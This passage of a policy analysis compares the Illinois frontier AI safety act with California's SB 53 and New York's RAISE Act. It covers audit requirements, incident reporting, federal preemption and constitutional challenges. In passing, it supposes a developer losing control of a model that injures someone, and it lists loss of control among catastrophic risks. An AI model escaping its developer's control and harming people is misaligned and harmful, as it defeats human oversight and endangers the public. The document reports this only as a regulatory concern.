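The table below compares the Illinois Act with the two laws its drafters borrowed from. The California entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), except the start date, which comes from the law firm Goodwin (2025). The New York entries come from the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, which Illinois's registration rules closely follow.

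| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
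| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Employee protections | For safety staff, who can sue under the AI law itself | None in the RAISE Act | For safety staff, who must sue under the Whistleblower Act |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the costs | Every year, plus a share of the costs |
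| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

A company covered by all three laws can mostly write one framework and one transparency report, but incidents will take more paperwork. If a developer lost control of a model and someone was hurt, the developer would have to report to California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois Attorney General. California would allow 15 days, but the other reports would be due within 72 hours.

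New York is stricter than Illinois in some ways. Its regulator can write binding rules, including new reporting requirements, while Illinois's IEMA-OHS can only recommend that the legislature change the law. New York also requires frameworks "in detail", which might make a vague promise harder to defend there.

California's SB 53 gives dismissed employees the most protection. A safety researcher who sues under it must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also grant a temporary order during the case. Staff in San Francisco may therefore be better off relying on California's law than on Illinois's.

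### How New York and California lost their audits

Reports disagree about whether New York requires audits. In June 2025, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill that had just passed. A legal alert, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, also mentions audit obligations, and some accounts describe a single audit instead of a yearly one. All of these are wrong. Neither the act that passed in 2025 nor the 2026 amendment requires an audit of any kind, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly notes. (The alert also gives a start date of July 1, 2027, but the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has January 1.)

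The confusion probably comes from the original bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025 with a yearly audit and protections for employees. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, singled out the audit as an obstacle to innovation. The New York State Senate's revised text, which the legislature passed in June, had neither the audit nor the employee protections, and the 2026 amendment removed more.

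| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Employee protections | Yes, including contractors | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Same | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
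| Maximum fine | 5% of the cost of training compute, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main test for a large developer | $100 million spent on training compute | Same | $500 million in yearly revenue |

The original fines would have increased with the amount a company spent on computing power to train its frontier models. A company that had spent $2 billion could have owed $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the current limit.

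Illinois's audit clause closely resembles the one New York dropped. Both require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting 90 days after the company is first covered. Both also require the lead auditor's signature and an assessment of internal controls. Illinois added rules on the auditor's competence and financial independence, but its law does not clearly give the Attorney General the right to read the unredacted report on request, as New York's original bill would have.

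California's lawmakers also tried twice to require audits. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits starting in 2026. SB 53 originally required them starting in 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. Both groups later opposed the Illinois audit requirement.

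Illinois also copied other changes from the same round of cuts in California, which raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The Illinois rule that a developer need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt therefore seems to have begun as a concession to opponents in California.

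The Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois bill, was one of the three sponsors of California's SB 53. Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the group had failed to win in California, and it applies two years earlier than California's would have.

### Whether other states have followed

No other state appears to have enacted an audit requirement like Illinois's. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of state laws on frontier AI covered only California, New York and Illinois.

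New York is the most likely to require outside audits next. On May 15, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), four days after Edly-Allen filed her first AI amendment in Illinois and before either Illinois chamber had voted. The bill would add a yearly outside audit requirement to the RAISE Act. It would leave less to negotiation between a developer and its auditor, because the state would have to set rules by July 2028 on how much access auditors get and what their reports must contain, and then review those rules every year.

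New York's audit would be narrower in one respect, because it would mainly cover whether a company followed its framework, kept its redactions within the law and made statements consistent with the auditor's findings. An Illinois auditor must also check the other duties in Section 10, such as whether the company sent its internal-use summaries to the state.

The Massachusetts language on outside evaluators, which Anthropic has supported, would go further than either state's audit.

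### Three states as a national standard

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that three large states with similar rules amount to a national standard. Senator Bill Cunningham estimates that the three states cover about 40% of the American AI market, but the figure seems to be his own, and no published calculation appears to support it. The states have about a fifth of the country's people and a quarter of its economic output, so AI sales would have to be unusually concentrated there for the estimate to be right. That is possible because California has so many technology companies, but 40% is best treated as a rough guess.

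The argument does not depend much on the figure. A developer can't publish its safety framework only in Illinois, because anyone can read it online. It would also make little sense to train a separate model for one state, or to test a model for dangerous capabilities only for the benefit of that state's residents. Once a company has done this work for one state, people everywhere can benefit from it. Even a small state could have this effect, as long as companies thought its market was worth keeping.

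But a shared practice is weaker than a national law. Texas's attorney general can't sue a company for breaking a promise that only Illinois requires it to keep. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to officials in the three states, who may share them with the federal government but don't have to. If Congress overrode the state laws, companies could abandon the practices those laws required.

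OpenAI wants matching state laws partly as a model for Congress. If Congress copies the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, every large developer in the country will need an auditor. A federal law based on California's, which requires no audit, could end the requirement even in Illinois, depending on how far it displaces state rules.

### Complying through a federal rule

Section 17 is the part of the Act that lets a developer follow a federal rule designated by IEMA-OHS instead. A federal rule qualifies only if it meets three main conditions:

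- Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, though the reports may go to a federal office.
- It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's.
- It requires independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

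Only Illinois requires a designated federal rule to include audits. California and New York also let developers follow a designated federal rule, but only in place of their incident-reporting requirements. New York requires a copy of each federal incident report.

A developer that chooses to comply through a designated federal rule and then breaks that rule also violates the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore act on a breach that federal officials had decided to ignore, although the Act's list of fines does not specifically mention breaches of a designated rule.

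It is less clear how much of the Act a federal rule could replace. A developer counts as complying with the Act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards. This could mean that a federal rule replaces only the Illinois duties that have a federal equivalent. If so, a company following a federal rule on audits and incidents would still have to register in Illinois and run its anonymous channel for employees. A company might argue that following the federal rule satisfies the whole Act, since the conditions for designation don't mention registration or employees. The narrower reading seems better, because the broader one would make the words "to the extent that" nearly pointless.

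No current federal rule seems to qualify. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, which do not require companies to hire auditors. Under the Act, IEMA-OHS "shall" designate one or more federal rules, but it presumably can't until a suitable one exists.

### The bar on local rules

Illinois's constitution gives its larger cities, including Chicago, broad *home rule* powers to govern themselves without the legislature's permission. The legislature can remove their power over a subject by declaring that only the state may regulate it. Section 35 does this for "the regulation of artificial intelligence frontier models", so Chicago could not require its own audits or ban a model it considered too dangerous.

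Illinois's bar on local rules might apply more broadly than its drafters intended, because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. California blocks only local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage that risk. If Chicago required chatbots to tell users that they were talking to a machine, a developer could argue that the city was regulating a frontier model, because many popular chatbots run on one. The city could reply that it was regulating a product, regardless of which model the product used. A rule about how employers or landlords use AI would be easier to defend, since it would regulate the user and not the model.

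The argument for barring local rules is that a handful of developers should not have to follow different rules in every town. The same companies make a similar argument to Congress about rules that differ from state to state.

### Where federal preemption stands

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called *preemption*. Congress can override state laws expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot override state law by executive order alone, because an order mainly directs federal agencies and does not change the law that binds the states.

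President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

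The task force's work has so far had little effect on frontier AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI each sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law from 2024. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws. A lawsuit can help change a state's law without a court victory, as in Colorado, though that state was already divided over its act.

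On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement with another theory, arguing that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory held for Colorado's law, it would apply poorly to the Illinois Act, because the Act's ban on misleading statements serves much the same purpose as the commission's policing of deceptive business practices.

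Only Congress could clearly override the Act, and it has been moving away from a broad ban on state laws. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended most of the Illinois Act.

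The June draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft might therefore have met Section 17's audit condition while stopping Illinois from enforcing its own law.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is narrower. As written, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the Illinois Act. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so employees could probably still use the Illinois Whistleblower Act. Whether the rest survives might depend on whether "new" includes duties that a state had already enacted.

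On November 19, Trahan called for a different approach, *floor preemption*, in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Illinois could then probably keep its audit requirement if the federal law had none. The outcome would be less clear if the federal law required an audit every two years but gave auditors a firm right to interview staff. Illinois's audit would be more frequent but arguably less thorough, and someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

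Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes floor preemption more likely to pass there. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress. A floor preemption bill would also need the Senate's approval and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has asked for much lighter rules.

In September, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and let states continue to oversee the industry. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason to act. Raoul will enforce the Illinois Act, so he has an interest in keeping it, but his request shows that one can support a federal law without giving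 up state laws.

For now, no federal statute overrides the Act, and companies should expect its first duties to apply on January 1.

### The interstate commerce argument

A court could also strike down parts of the Act, even if Congress does nothing. Nobody appears to have sued over it yet, but opponents have two main constitutional arguments.

One possible legal challenge concerns trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. An opponent could argue that Illinois is regulating work done almost entirely elsewhere. A company might train its model in Texas and test it in California, yet have to hire an auditor because of an Illinois law. If many states required audits under different rules, the combined cost could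 be considerable.

The Supreme Court made this kind of argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. The Court rejected the producers' challenge, holding that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Illinois's law also treats local and out-of-state developers alike. The three states' rules are similar enough that a company can follow all of them at once, so the burden of conflicting laws is still mostly hypothetical.

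The Illinois law is more open to legal challenge than New York's RAISE Act in one way. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that MultiState thinks may help it survive legal challenges. The Illinois law has such a limit only in its registration section. If Illinois tried to fine a company that had never offered a model there, the company would have a strong defense. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois corporate takeover law that could have applied to deals with no connection to the state. A court could avoid the problem by reading the AI law as covering only companies that do business in Illinois.

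### The compelled speech argument

The other argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The Act requires companies to publish frameworks, risk summaries and audit reports. An opponent could argue that catastrophic risk from AI is disputed, and that Illinois is forcing companies to give opinions about it.

Recent cases offer some support for this. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court thought the requirement probably made companies give opinions about harmful content and act as the state's censors. It also ruled against a California law that made social media companies explain how they handled categories of content such as hate speech.

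Illinois has good replies. Courts usually allow a state to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Much of what the Act requires is information of this kind, such as a model's release date, the tests a company ran and whether it followed its own rules. The California cases concerned companies' views about other people's speech, while Illinois is asking about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act also lets each company choose its own thresholds and describe its own methods, so the state doesn't dictate a position on how dangerous AI is. Illinois is also in a different federal circuit, whose judges don't have to follow those rulings.

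The risk summaries are harder to defend than the basic facts, because a conclusion such as "low risk" involves judgment. The ban on misleading statements may be the most vulnerable part. States can punish false advertising, but the ban seems to cover interviews and blog posts too. If a chief executive wrote an essay arguing that fears of AI catastrophe were exaggerated, a court would probably treat it as political speech and protect it much more strongly than advertising. The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would help, but a company might still hesitate to publish the essay if it had to prove its opinion was reasonable.

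A successful challenge would probably not invalidate the whole Act. The Illinois General Assembly made its provisions severable, so a court can remove one and leave the others. For example, if a court ruled that Illinois could not make companies publish their audit reports, the yearly audit could continue and the state would still receive a redacted copy.
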